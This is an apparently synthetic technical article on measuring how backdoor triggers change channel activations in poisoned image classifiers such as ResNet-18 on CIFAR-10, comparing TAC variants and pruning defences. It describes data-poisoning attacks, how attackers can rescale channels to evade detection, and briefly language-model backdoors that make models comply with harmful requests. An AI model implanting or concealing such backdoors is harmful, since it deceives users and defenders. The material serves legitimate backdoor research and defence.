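# Ranking convolutional channels by activation difference between triggered and clean inputs

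## Backdoored image classifiers and the comparison of triggered with clean images

A backdoored image classifier is a neural network that labels ordinary pictures correctly but predicts a class chosen by an attacker whenever a picture contains a particular alteration, called the trigger. The trigger can be as small as a white square in one corner. Attackers usually implant this behaviour during training, and a customer who tests the finished network on ordinary pictures will find nothing wrong. An image classifier computes several thousand intermediate grids of numbers on the way from picture to prediction. Someone who knows the trigger can run the same picture with and without it to see which grids change and by how much. Sorting the grids by the size of the change ranks the network's internal parts by their response to the trigger.

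### Channels, feature maps and ResNet-18

Researchers have made many of these measurements on a small network, ResNet-18, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. CIFAR-10 holds 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplane and automobile. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed ResNet-18 for much larger photographs, so researchers adapt its early layers for CIFAR-10. For instance, Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, use a small first filter that moves one pixel at a time and omit the early step that shrinks the image.

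The network consists mostly of convolutional layers. Each of these layers turns one stack of grids into another (a colour picture is a stack of three grids, for red, green and blue). Each output grid comes from one filter, a small block of weights that slides across the input. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A filter and its output make up a channel, and the grid a channel produces for a given picture is its feature map. Because the same filter is used at every position, the values in a feature map all measure one pattern at different places. Many papers call a channel a neuron.

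Two further operations follow each convolution inside the network's blocks. The first is batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. It replaces each value x in a channel by

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns, one pair per channel. During training μ and σ² come from the small batch of pictures in hand. Afterwards they are constants, and the whole operation becomes a fixed linear rescaling. The comparison of triggered with clean pictures has to run in this fixed mode, because otherwise a picture's values would depend on which other pictures shared its batch.

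The second operation, ReLU, turns negative values, called pre-activations like all of its inputs, into zero and leaves other values unchanged. A trigger can therefore raise a pre-activation from −3 to −1 without changing what later layers receive. In ResNet-18, a shortcut adds the input of each two-layer block to the block's result, channel by channel, just before the final ReLU. "The output of a channel" can thus mean the value before or after that addition.

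The common version of ResNet-18 has 4,800 convolutional channels. The first layer has 64. Four stages follow, each with four convolutional layers, and the layers have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels in the successive stages, which brings the count to 3,904. The remaining 896 are in three small convolutions on the shortcuts, one at each point where the width grows from one stage to the next. Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, give 4,810 neurons for ResNet-18, which matches if their figure includes the ten class outputs. The network has about 11 million weights, so channels are a far coarser unit of inspection.

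Feature maps get smaller as the number of channels grows. In the CIFAR-10 version they measure 32 by 32 in the first stage and 4 by 4 in the last, so a last-stage channel yields only 16 values per picture. The network then averages each of the 512 last-stage maps into a single number. For every class, the final linear classifier computes a weighted sum of those 512 numbers plus a constant, and it predicts the class with the largest sum. A trigger can therefore change the prediction only by changing those 512 numbers. For this reason, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the penultimate layer, just before the classifier, where the effects of earlier layers accumulate.

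### How poisoned training data implants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the standard method for backdooring an image classifier. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them false labels and adds them to the training set. Ordinary training then reduces errors on all the images, so the classifier learns to fit both the correct and the false labels. The false labels are usually all the same class, called the target class.

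In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data. About 50 poisoned pictures in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. Wu and Wang exclude images that already belong to the target class from the attack success rate, as does Hwang and Seok's formal definition. Without this exclusion, a model with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10, because each class makes up a tenth of the test images.

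Three triggers recur in the measurements:

- BadNets, named after the paper, overwrites a fixed patch of the picture. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, give a 3-by-3 white square as a typical case.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, lays a second image, such as a Hello Kitty drawing, faintly over the whole picture.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the picture slightly with a smooth, fixed warp that people rarely notice.

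Unlike the other two attacks, WaNet requires the attacker to control training as well as data. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained normally picked up pixel-level artefacts of the warping. They therefore added images with other, random warps and correct labels, which forces the network to respond to the chosen warp.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, report how these attacks perform on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10:

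| Attack | Poisoned share of training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.7% | – |
| BadNets | 5% | 94.5% | 100% |
| BadNets | 0.3% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Blend | 5% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Blend | 0.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| WaNet | 5% | 93.4% | 98.5% |
| WaNet | 2% | 93.5% | 95.3% |

No attack in the table lowers clean accuracy by more than 1.3 points, so a buyer could hardly detect a backdoor from clean accuracy. A poisoning rate of 0.3% is roughly 150 images.

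Pruning a channel means setting its output to zero for every picture. This tests what the channel does. If the attack success rate falls and clean accuracy holds, the channel carried part of the attack and little else. Wu and Wang instead zero a channel's weights but keep its additive constant, so a pruned channel may still put out a fixed value.

### The paired experiment

An activation gap is any number that measures how much a channel's activation differs between triggered and clean inputs. To compute it, researchers make a triggered copy of each picture in a test set, pass both versions through the network, and record the feature map of every channel. For each channel, they subtract one map from the other, position by position, reduce the grid of differences to a single number, and average that number over the pictures. They then sort the channels of a layer from the largest average to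 the smallest. The best-known version, trigger-activated change (TAC), comes from *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* by Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack and measured the length of the difference between the two maps.

The experiment takes little compute. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, it requires 20,000 runs of the network and no training, and it produces one number for each of the 4,800 channels.

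The method compares two versions of the same picture that differ only in the trigger, so every difference between their feature maps comes from the trigger. If the researcher instead compared a batch of triggered pictures with a batch of different clean ones, the result would also include differences between their subjects, such as dogs and lorries.

Pairing triggered and clean images does not separate the effect of the backdoor from the ordinary effect of altering an image. A white square has edges, so a channel that responds to edges will respond to the square even in a network without a backdoor. The triggers also differ greatly in how much they alter the image. Tajalli and colleagues summed the absolute pixel changes on CIFAR-10 and got 13.2 per image for the patch, 46.5 for the warp and 230 for the blended image. A large activation gap under Blend may therefore reflect little more than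 a large change in the input. Researchers can control for this by repeating the experiment with the same trigger on a benign reference model, which has the same design but was trained without poisoned data.

Only someone who has the trigger can compare triggered with clean images. Researchers have it because they plant the backdoors they study. A defender usually has only the suspect model and a small set of clean images, as Dunnett and colleagues assume throughout their survey of defences. Zheng and colleagues therefore present TAC as a way to study backdoors and say that it cannot serve as a defence. Iwahana and colleagues call it an oracle metric, meaning that it relies on information a defender is still trying to find.

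The ranking is nevertheless useful as a reference for judging methods that must infer the responsible channels from weights or clean images alone. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes a version of the measurement in its public toolkit for backdoor research, and Tajalli and colleagues were still using TAC in October 2026.

### The early comparisons

Comparing activations on triggered and clean images dates back to the BadNets paper. Gu and colleagues backdoored a network that detects American traffic signs and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. One of the triggers was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. In the model they examined, the poisoned images had randomly chosen wrong labels instead of a single target class. They averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, over clean images and over triggered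 ones, and plotted both averages and their difference. They reported that three groups of neurons were active if and only if the trigger was present, and that the trigger did not affect the others.

A plot of averages is weak evidence for such a strong claim, because small differences are hard to see and a channel that rises on some pictures and falls on others can show no average change. As a second piece of evidence, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights feeding the three groups by factors of up to 100 and then had the network retrained on Swedish traffic signs. At the highest factor, accuracy on triggered signs was 30.8%, against 61.6% without the amplification, so the groups clearly influenced the predictions. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, which suggests that these channels, at least once amplified, were also active on clean signs.

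In these first experiments, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of a backdoored digit recogniser that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. Their visualizations of the traffic-sign network showed no such filters. They attributed this partly to the signs, and hence the triggers, appearing at many sizes and angles, which might lead the network to build its trigger detector over several layers.

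A year later, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) repeated the comparison on other backdoored networks in *Fine-Pruning*. One was a face recognition network whose trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. It had a clean accuracy of 97.8% and an attack success rate of 100%. Again, some channels in the last convolutional layer were, on average, active on triggered pictures and inactive on clean ones. Because they were designing a defence, they could not rank channels by this difference. Instead, they ranked channels by their activity on clean pictures alone and pruned the least active first, on the theory that the backdoor uses channels that clean pictures don't need.

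Liu and colleagues then built an attack that does not need separate channels for the trigger. The attacker prunes the idle channels, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the idle channels back as decoys. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer then stayed idle on both clean and triggered pictures, and the rest handled both. Poisoning therefore often produces separate channels for the trigger, but not always. They also point out that a backdoor could work by suppressing channels that ordinary pictures activate, or by changing how strongly a channel responds. Measuring the difference in activation between triggered and clean pictures can detect such changes, but listing idle channels does not.

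Both papers showed the contrast as a picture. A ranking gives every channel a number, which raises three questions that cannot be answered from a plot. The first is which channels respond, and whether they are the same under a different trigger or measurement method. The second is how unequal the responses are, such as whether the top channel changes twice as much as a typical one or fifty times as much. The third is how many channels matter. This depends on the definition of "matter", because the channels that hold most of a layer's total change may not be the ones whose removal stops the attack.

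## What the activation gap of a channel measures

The paired experiment yields two feature maps per channel for every image. Even in the last stage of ResNet-18, where the maps are smallest, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images give 320,000 values per channel. To rank the channels, these values must be reduced to one number for each channel. Researchers have done this in several ways, some of which rank the channels quite differently, and two very different quantities share a name.

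Let a(x) be a channel's feature map for a clean image x, and a(x′) its map for the triggered copy. The difference map is d(x) = a(x′) − a(x). Each map has n cells, and there are N images. A researcher has to decide whether to record the maps before or after ReLU, whether to subtract them before or after summarizing them, how to summarize a map, and whether and when to discard the sign of the differences.

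### Three formulas and two meanings of TAC

The simplest gap compares averages. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, give it as the pruning rule of Neural Cleanse, an earlier defence. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to the input that sends all images to that class, and it treats an abnormally small change as the likely trigger. It then prunes neurons in decreasing order of

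gap = | (mean of z over clean images) − (mean of z over triggered images) |,

where z is the neuron's activation, and stops when the backdoor no longer works. As Tan and Shokri point out, the rule assumes that the backdoor works through a large change in activation, which an attacker can avoid by scaling the relevant activations down. The formula also assumes one activation per image. A convolutional channel has n of them, so applying the rule to a channel takes an extra step, such as averaging the map.

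Zheng and colleagues keep the whole map until after the subtraction. Their trigger-activated change is

TAC = (1/N) · Σ ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖₂,

with the sum running over the images. The double bars stand for the L2 norm: square the difference in every cell, add up the squares and take the square root. The result is the straight-line distance between the two maps, if one thinks of each map as a point with n coordinates. Averaging over images comes last.

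Iwahana and colleagues credit TAC to Zheng and colleagues but define it, for a single neuron, as

TAC = (1/N) · Σ [a(x′) − a(x)].

This formula contains no norm, so the result can be negative. It is much closer to the Neural Cleanse rule. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so on the same images and with the same trigger the two gaps are identical except for the sign. A reader who sees "TAC" on a plot's axis therefore has to check which formula it refers to. Sorting by the signed value puts the channels that the trigger suppresses most strongly at the bottom, whereas sorting by the absolute value can put them at the top.

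The sign is useful in the penultimate layer, where Iwahana and colleagues apply their formula. There the final classifier weights and adds up the 512 values to score each class. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights for class j, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the channels' signed mean changes, then the trigger changes the average score of class j by exactly

w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₅₁₂S₅₁₂.

Iwahana and colleagues approximate the network's output for a triggered image by adding the signed changes to the 512 values of the clean image. The result is approximate for any single image, because the changes vary from image to image. Norms cannot be used for this calculation because they do not show whether a channel's value rose or fell.

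Researchers have since applied the signed version to language models, where a trigger may be a word, a writing style or a sentence structure. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) treats the mean changes at each layer as a vector and compares the vectors of different backdoors, all of which made the model comply with harmful requests. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. The comparison would mean little with norms instead of signed changes, because norms are never negative and two backdoors that pushed the same units in opposite directions could look identical.

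The BackdoorBench toolkit has another variant with nearly the same name. Its *Analysis Tools* define "Trigger Activation Change" as "the average (absolute) activation change between images with and without triggers". The definition is ambiguous about whether the absolute value applies to each cell or to the average. The tools use the poisoned training set by default, whereas Zheng and colleagues used test images.

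### Which changes cancel out

Zheng and colleagues subtract the maps and then take the norm, which differs from taking the norm of each map and then subtracting. The difference of the norms can never exceed the norm of the difference, and may be far smaller. Suppose a channel has a value of 5 at the edge of an aeroplane's wing and 0 everywhere else, and a warping trigger moves the edge by one cell. Both maps have a norm of 5, so the channel is as active as before and the difference of the norms is 0, even though the next layer receives a different map. The difference map contains one −5 and one +5, so its norm is √50, or about 7.1.

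The order also matters when averaging over images. If a channel has one value per image, and the trigger raises it by 4 on half the images and lowers it by 4 on the other half, the signed mean and the Neural Cleanse gap are both 0. TAC is 4 because it averages the sizes of the changes.

In a backdoored classifier, the trigger could lower a channel's value on some inputs and raise it on others. For example, if the value is normally high for lorries and low for dogs, a trigger that moves both towards a middling value typical of the target class will lower it on lorries and raise it on dogs. The channel would then help erase the evidence for the true class, but a comparison of averages could miss it because the two changes can cancel out.

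The two kinds of gap also require different data. A researcher can estimate a difference of averages from two unrelated batches of images, though with some sampling noise. Computing TAC requires the clean and triggered versions of every image, because the subtraction happens inside the norm.

TAC is an average of norms, so it cannot be negative. It equals zero only if the trigger leaves every cell of the channel's map unchanged on every image. In the last stage of ResNet-18, each cell depends on the whole image, so even a small patch in one corner can alter any cell. Channels unrelated to the backdoor will therefore usually have a TAC above zero.

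Adding more images does not remove this floor. Suppose the trigger shifts each of the 16 cells of an unrelated channel by 0.5, up or down at random. The norm of the difference is √(16 × 0.25) = 2 for every image, so TAC is 2 however large the test set is. A channel that the trigger raises by 0.5 in every cell of every image also has a TAC of 2. The signed mean distinguishes the two channels because, as the number of images grows, it tends towards 0 for the random shifts but stays at 0.5 for the consistent ones.

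A positive TAC is therefore evidence that a channel belongs to the backdoor only if it is large compared with a baseline, such as the TAC of other channels or a benign model's response to the same trigger. Tajalli and colleagues also compute the benign model's response.

### Three channels in three different orders

The activation gap depends heavily on how each channel's map is summarized. Suppose three channels each produce a 4-by-4 map, and the trigger has the same effect on every image. It raises channel A by 16 in one cell and leaves the other 15 unchanged. It raises channel B by 2 in every cell. In channel C, it raises half of the cells by 3 and lowers the rest by 3.

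| Summary of the difference map | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change | 1 | 2 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Mean absolute change | 1 | 2 | 3 | C, B, A |
| L2 norm | 16 | 8 | 12 | A, C, B |
| Largest absolute change | 16 | 2 | 3 | A, C, B |

Each channel comes first in some row and last in another. The L2 norm favours A because squaring gives large changes extra weight. One change of 16 adds 256 to the sum of squares, while sixteen changes of 2 add only 64. The mean puts C last because C's rises and falls cancel. BackdoorBench's variant puts C first if "absolute" applies to each cell, and last if it applies to the average.

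For any difference map, the four summaries obey a fixed inequality:

|mean change| ≤ mean absolute change ≤ L2 norm / √n ≤ largest absolute change.

For B, all four of these equal 2, because every cell changes by the same amount in the same direction. For A they are 1, 1, 4 and 16, which is typical of a change concentrated in one place. For C they are 0, 3, 3 and 3, and the jump after the first number is due to cancellation. Two of these numbers together describe a channel better than either alone. Dividing by √n is necessary because the L2 norm grows with the size of the map, which makes layers harder to compare.

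The right ranking depends on what the network does with the map next. ResNet-18 averages its last-stage maps, so the classifier receives only the mean change. If the changes in the example were in those final maps, C would not affect the prediction, despite its norm of 12, and B would have twice the effect of A at equal weights, although its norm is half as large. In earlier layers, the next operation is another convolution, whose filters can respond to the contrast between neighbouring cells. Such a filter might detect C's pattern of rises and falls, which the mean would miss.

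The same ambiguity affects published values. For BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues report a highest TAC of 3.90 in the final convolutional layer of ResNet-18. Each map has 16 cells, so if the change is the same on every image, this value could come from a rise of about 0.98 in every cell or a rise of 3.9 in a single cell. TAC alone cannot distinguish these cases, although after averaging, the classifier would receive a change of about 0.98 in the first and 0.24 in the second.

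### Measuring before or after ReLU

Zheng and colleagues (2022) compute TAC from the output of a layer's linear step. They count batch normalization as part of that step, so they compare pre-activations after batch normalization and before ReLU. Tajalli and colleagues (October 2026) use the same norm and averaging but apply them to the maps after the activation function. The two groups' TAC values are therefore different measurements, even where both study BadNets on ResNet-18.

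ReLU never moves two values further apart. If both are positive, their difference stays the same. If both are negative, it becomes zero, and if they have opposite signs, it shrinks to the positive value. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a property that Zheng and colleagues use for another purpose. Applying ReLU to a pair of maps therefore either reduces TAC or leaves it unchanged.

The reduction can be very uneven across channels. Suppose that, without the trigger, every cell of channels A, B and C has a pre-activation of −2. With the trigger, one cell of A rises to 14 and the rest stay at −2. All of B's cells rise to 0. Half of C's cells rise to 1, and the other half fall to −5.

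| Summary | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change before ReLU | 1 | 2 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Mean change after ReLU | 0.88 | 0 | 0.5 | A, C, B |
| L2 norm before ReLU | 16 | 8 | 12 | A, C, B |
| L2 norm after ReLU | 14 | 0 | 2.8 | A, C, B |

Ranked by mean change, channel B drops from first place before ReLU to last place after it, because its whole response is below zero. C's mean change becomes positive, because ReLU removes the decreases and keeps part of the increases. The L2 norm ranks the channels in the same order before and after ReLU, but C's gap shrinks from three quarters of A's to one fifth. Measuring after ReLU can therefore make a response look more concentrated in the top channel than it was in the pre-activations.

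Post-ReLU maps are better for studying what the backdoor does, because a change that ReLU removes cannot influence the prediction. Pre-activations also include those changes, so they are better for finding every channel whose filter responds to the trigger.

The shortcuts in ResNet-18 complicate the choice of where to record activations in the second layer of each block. Suppose the convolution outputs −3 for the clean image and −1 for the triggered one, and the shortcut adds 5 to both. ReLU then receives 2 and 4, and the whole change passes through. Applying ReLU directly to the convolution's output would give 0 for both images and hide the change. But a map recorded after the addition and ReLU also includes any change that arrives through the shortcut, so it no longer measures the response of one filter alone.

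In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues used pre-activations because cutting off the negative values distorts a channel's distribution over images. They took the largest value in each map and compared the distributions of these maxima for 1,000 images with and without the trigger, again on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The two distributions nearly coincided in a typical benign channel but had clearly different centres in a typical backdoor channel, where the combined distribution had two peaks.

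Comparing whole distributions can detect a channel whose values spread out while their average stays the same. But taking the maximum first hides changes in cells that stay below it. If a channel has a peak of 20 and the trigger raises another cell from 0 to 16, the maximum stays at 20, although the L2 norm of the difference is 16.

The plots show only selected channels, so they do not establish that all channels fall neatly into two groups. Zheng and colleagues assume that the average maximum shifts substantially only in backdoor channels, and state that their defence methods work only where this holds. TAC is usually positive for every channel, so it does not divide them this cleanly.

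### A test of three norms on one traffic-sign network

Xu, Liu and colleagues (*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, 2019) examined which norm best distinguishes triggered images. They trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on GTSRB, a dataset of 43 classes of German traffic signs, with a small square as the trigger. They plotted histograms of the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm (the largest absolute value) for the 128 channels of the final convolutional layer.

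They did this for clean images, images with the attacker's trigger, images with a reverse-engineered trigger, and images with both. The largest value in the histogram rose under all three norms whenever a trigger was present, and it rose most under L-infinity.

This is consistent with the square producing a high value in a few cells of some channels, as the trigger does in channel A. Unlike a maximum, a sum over the whole map dilutes such a peak. Under a trigger that covers the whole picture, such as Blend, more channels might respond like B, and L-infinity would lose its advantage.

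However, Xu and colleagues compared norms of activation maps, not norms of differences between maps. A channel that peaks at 30 on both clean and triggered signs has a larger norm than one that peaks at 0 on clean signs and 6 on triggered ones, but only the second has an activation gap. The experiment therefore supports using the maximum to tell triggered images from clean ones, but it does not test ranking channels by their largest change.

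Xu and colleagues then pruned channels using the L-infinity norm. They started with a threshold of about 32, the highest activation on clean images, and lowered it step by step to remove channels with high values.

| Pruning threshold | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate, attacker's trigger | Attack success rate, reverse-engineered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 96.91% | 81.61% | 74.36% |
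| 7 | 95.21% | 48.42% | 40.87% |
| 6 | 91.38% | 42.99% | 35.90% |

At a threshold of 7, the attack still succeeded on almost half of the triggered signs. Lowering the threshold to 6 reduced the attack success rate by another 5.4 points but also lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points. Using norms instead of differences may be part of the problem. A threshold of 7 is less than a quarter of the highest clean activation, so it probably also removed channels that respond strongly to ordinary signs and kept channels that the trigger raised moderately from zero. Recognizing a triggered image is also easier than stopping the attack, because one conspicuous channel may be enough to recognize the image, while the attack may use many channels.

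Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning by L-infinity works better than pruning by L1 or L2, but they give pruning results only for L-infinity. They base the comparison on the histograms.

A test on one network with one trigger cannot establish which norm is best in general, though it can show that a statistic sometimes works and that good separation of triggered images does not guarantee effective pruning. Even with the same trigger and architecture, the size of the gap depends on random choices made during training. Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds for each of four attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in the image. The median coefficient of variation of TAC (its standard deviation across seeds divided by its mean) was 16.5%. When they ranked the four attacks by TAC, the rankings from two seeds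 differed, on average, in the order of one of the six pairs of attacks. Xu and colleagues report no repeated training, so their results do not show whether L-infinity would keep its lead in a second network trained the same way.

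## How normalization changes the ranking

A network's activation gaps can change even without retraining. Two networks that make the same prediction on every possible image can have opposite channel rankings.

### Rescaling a channel without changing the predictions

Suppose a channel passes ReLU(z) to the next layer, which multiplies it by a weight v. Pick any positive number c. Multiply the weights and the additive constant that produce z by c, and divide v by c. Then

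(v/c) · ReLU(c·z) = (v/c) · c · ReLU(z) = v · ReLU(z),

‖c·a(x′) − c·a(x)‖₂ = c · ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖₂.

The next layer receives exactly what it received before (first line), but the channel's gap has grown c-fold (second line). If two channels have gaps of 8 and 2, dividing the first channel by 8 and multiplying the second by 4 gives gaps of 1 and 8, which reverses their ranking without changing any prediction.

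*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves the same result for rankings by variance. Rescaling can put the units of a ReLU layer in any order, as long as each has some variance. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) treats a quantity that changes in this way as a property of the particular parameters, not of the function the network computes. An attacker who supplies a finished model could therefore shrink the gap of a conspicuous channel without weakening the attack.

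Batch normalization removes part of this freedom. Multiplying a convolution's weights by c also multiplies the channel's mean and standard deviation by c, so normalization cancels the change (apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε). But the learned scale γ and shift β are applied after normalization. Multiplying both by c and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by c still multiplies the activation difference by c without changing the predictions. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) calls this the "γ-W rescaling effect". The shortcuts in ResNet-18 tie the scales of some layers together, because everything added into one channel has to be rescaled by the same c, but each of the 512 channels before the classifier can still be rescaled independently.

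Batch normalization also limits how far poisoning can shift a channel on average. Let ρ be the share of training images that carry the trigger, and D the difference between the channel's average on those images and on the rest. This difference alone contributes ρ(1 − ρ)D² to the variance that batch normalization records. The layer then divides by the square root of that variance, so after normalization the average shift cannot exceed

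|γ| / √(ρ(1 − ρ)).

At a poisoning rate of 5% the limit is about 4.6 times |γ|, and at 0.3% it is about 18 times |γ|. Because γ can take any value, the limit constrains the shift only relative to the channel's scale.

### Dividing by the channel's ordinary variation

An obvious remedy is to measure each gap in units of the channel's normal variation:

standardized gap = TAC / (√n · s),

where s is the standard deviation of the channel's values over all cells of all clean images. Rescaling the channel multiplies both TAC and s by c, so the ratio stays the same. The factor √n removes the effect of map size. A value of 2 means that a typical cell moves by about two clean standard deviations when the trigger appears.

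The standard deviation should be computed from clean images, not taken from |γ|. The model already stores |γ|, and *New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) notes that it approximates the channel's standard deviation, but in a backdoored model it reflects the variation over clean and poisoned training images together. At a 5% poisoning rate, a channel that the trigger shifts by 10 clean standard deviations would appear to shift by only 4.2 if measured in units of |γ|.

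The formula fails for channels that are nearly zero on clean images. Suppose one channel has a standard deviation of 0.001 on clean images, and the trigger raises every cell by 0.01. Its standardized gap is 10. Another channel has a standard deviation of 1 and rises by 5, so its standardized gap is 5. The first channel ranks higher, although its change may be far too small to affect any prediction. If a channel is exactly zero on every clean image, its standardized gap is undefined. This weakness is serious here because the channels that Liu and colleagues found active on triggered faces were inactive on clean ones.

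Measuring before ReLU helps with some of these channels. *Operation-Aware Soft Channel Pruning using Differentiable Masks* (2020) models the output of batch normalization as a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation |γ|. If β is −3|γ|, only about one value in 740 is positive, so the channel is almost always zero after ReLU but still varies before it. Measuring before ReLU doesn't help when γ is tiny, because the channel is almost constant in both places. Adding a small constant to s keeps the division from producing huge scores, but the constant doesn't scale with the channel, so the ranking again depends on each channel's arbitrary scale.

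Channels with equal standardized gaps are not necessarily equally important. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues defend against backdoors by capping each neuron's activation at a level typical of clean images. They found that a uniform rule, such as capping every neuron at the level that covers 98% of its clean values, worked poorly against advanced attacks. They attribute this to differences in how much neurons contribute: the attack takes over some completely and leaves others alone, and some serve both clean recognition and the backdoor. Their method instead fits a separate cap for each neuron and tightens it only as far as accuracy on clean images allows.

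### Comparing whole distributions

A standardized gap summarizes the clean distribution by its width alone. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng and colleagues use more of its shape. They assume that the per-image maxima described earlier form one bell curve over clean images and another over triggered images, and that the two centres are far apart only in backdoor channels. They derive two scores from this assumption.

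The entropy score is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images carry the trigger. The defender rescales each channel's values to mean 0 and variance 1 and computes the differential entropy,

h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz,

where p is the density of the rescaled values. Among all distributions with variance 1, the bell curve has the highest entropy, about 1.42. A distribution with two separate peaks has less, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious. Because the defender rescales the values first, multiplying a channel by c has no effect on its score.

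A channel that recognizes one class is the most obvious source of false alarms. On CIFAR-10, a channel that responds only to trucks has high activations on a tenth of the images. At the 10% poisoning rate that Zheng and colleagues used, a backdoor channel also has high activations on roughly a tenth, so the two distributions could look the same. The method therefore depends on class-specific channels having a less sharp division between high and low activations than backdoor channels do.

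The other score needs only clean images. During training, batch normalization stored each channel's mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃ over clean and poisoned images mixed together. The defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images and measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two bell curves it is

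KL = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²) / (2σ̃²) − 1/2.

The score is 0 if the two pairs of statistics agree. Multiplying the convolution's weights by c scales all four quantities and leaves the score unchanged. The formula does not include γ.

The score shrinks quickly when the attacker poisons fewer images. For example, if a channel has a clean mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises it by 10, a 10% poisoning rate gives a stored mean of 1, a stored variance of 10 and a score of 0.75. At 0.3%, the stored mean is 0.03, the stored variance is 1.3 and the score is 0.016. This score is about 47 times smaller, even though the trigger still raises the channel by 10. Zheng and colleagues did not have to deal with rates this low.

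For both scores, they pruned every channel more than three standard deviations from its layer's average in the suspicious direction. The table gives the attack success rates after pruning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. It also gives the rates for pruning by the L-infinity norm, the raw-size criterion from the traffic-sign experiment described earlier.

| Attack | No pruning | L-infinity | Entropy | KL |
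|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| BadNets, each class to the next | 93.9% | 6.7% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label attack | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| WaNet | 99.7% | 99.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Blend | 99.6% | 99.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Refool (a reflection as trigger) | 98.4% | 98.5% | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| Input-aware (a new trigger per image) | 97.9% | 88.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

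Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.9 points in every case. Zheng and colleagues write that both methods bring the attack success rate below 1%, but in their results entropy does so for four of the seven attacks and KL for two. Still, ranking by raw size failed against six attacks that both scores largely stopped. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, both scores brought the success rate of every attack below 2% except Refool, which stayed at 17.1% and 23.8%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that Refool's clean and triggered distributions are closer together. The KL score needed only ten clean images to remove BadNets, Blend and the clean-label attack.

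These are good results for a defence but weaker evidence for a ranking, because they show only that the pruned outliers included channels the attack needed, not whether those channels were ranked correctly.

### A benign model as the control

Running inputs with the same trigger through a benign reference model directly checks whether an activation difference comes from a learned backdoor or from an ordinary response to an altered image. Standardizing or comparing distributions does not distinguish the two.

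*Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compares the activation distributions of a neuron in the penultimate layer of ResNet-18 with and without the trigger. The distributions were almost the same in a clean CIFAR-10 classifier but clearly apart in a poisoned one. This example covers only one neuron, but Cheng and colleagues examined more. In each of twelve models, one clean and eleven backdoored, they used an attribution method to select the 1% of twelfth-layer neurons most important for triggered images. They then used these neurons to compare 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. The two groups overlapped completely in the clean model and separated in all eleven backdoored models.

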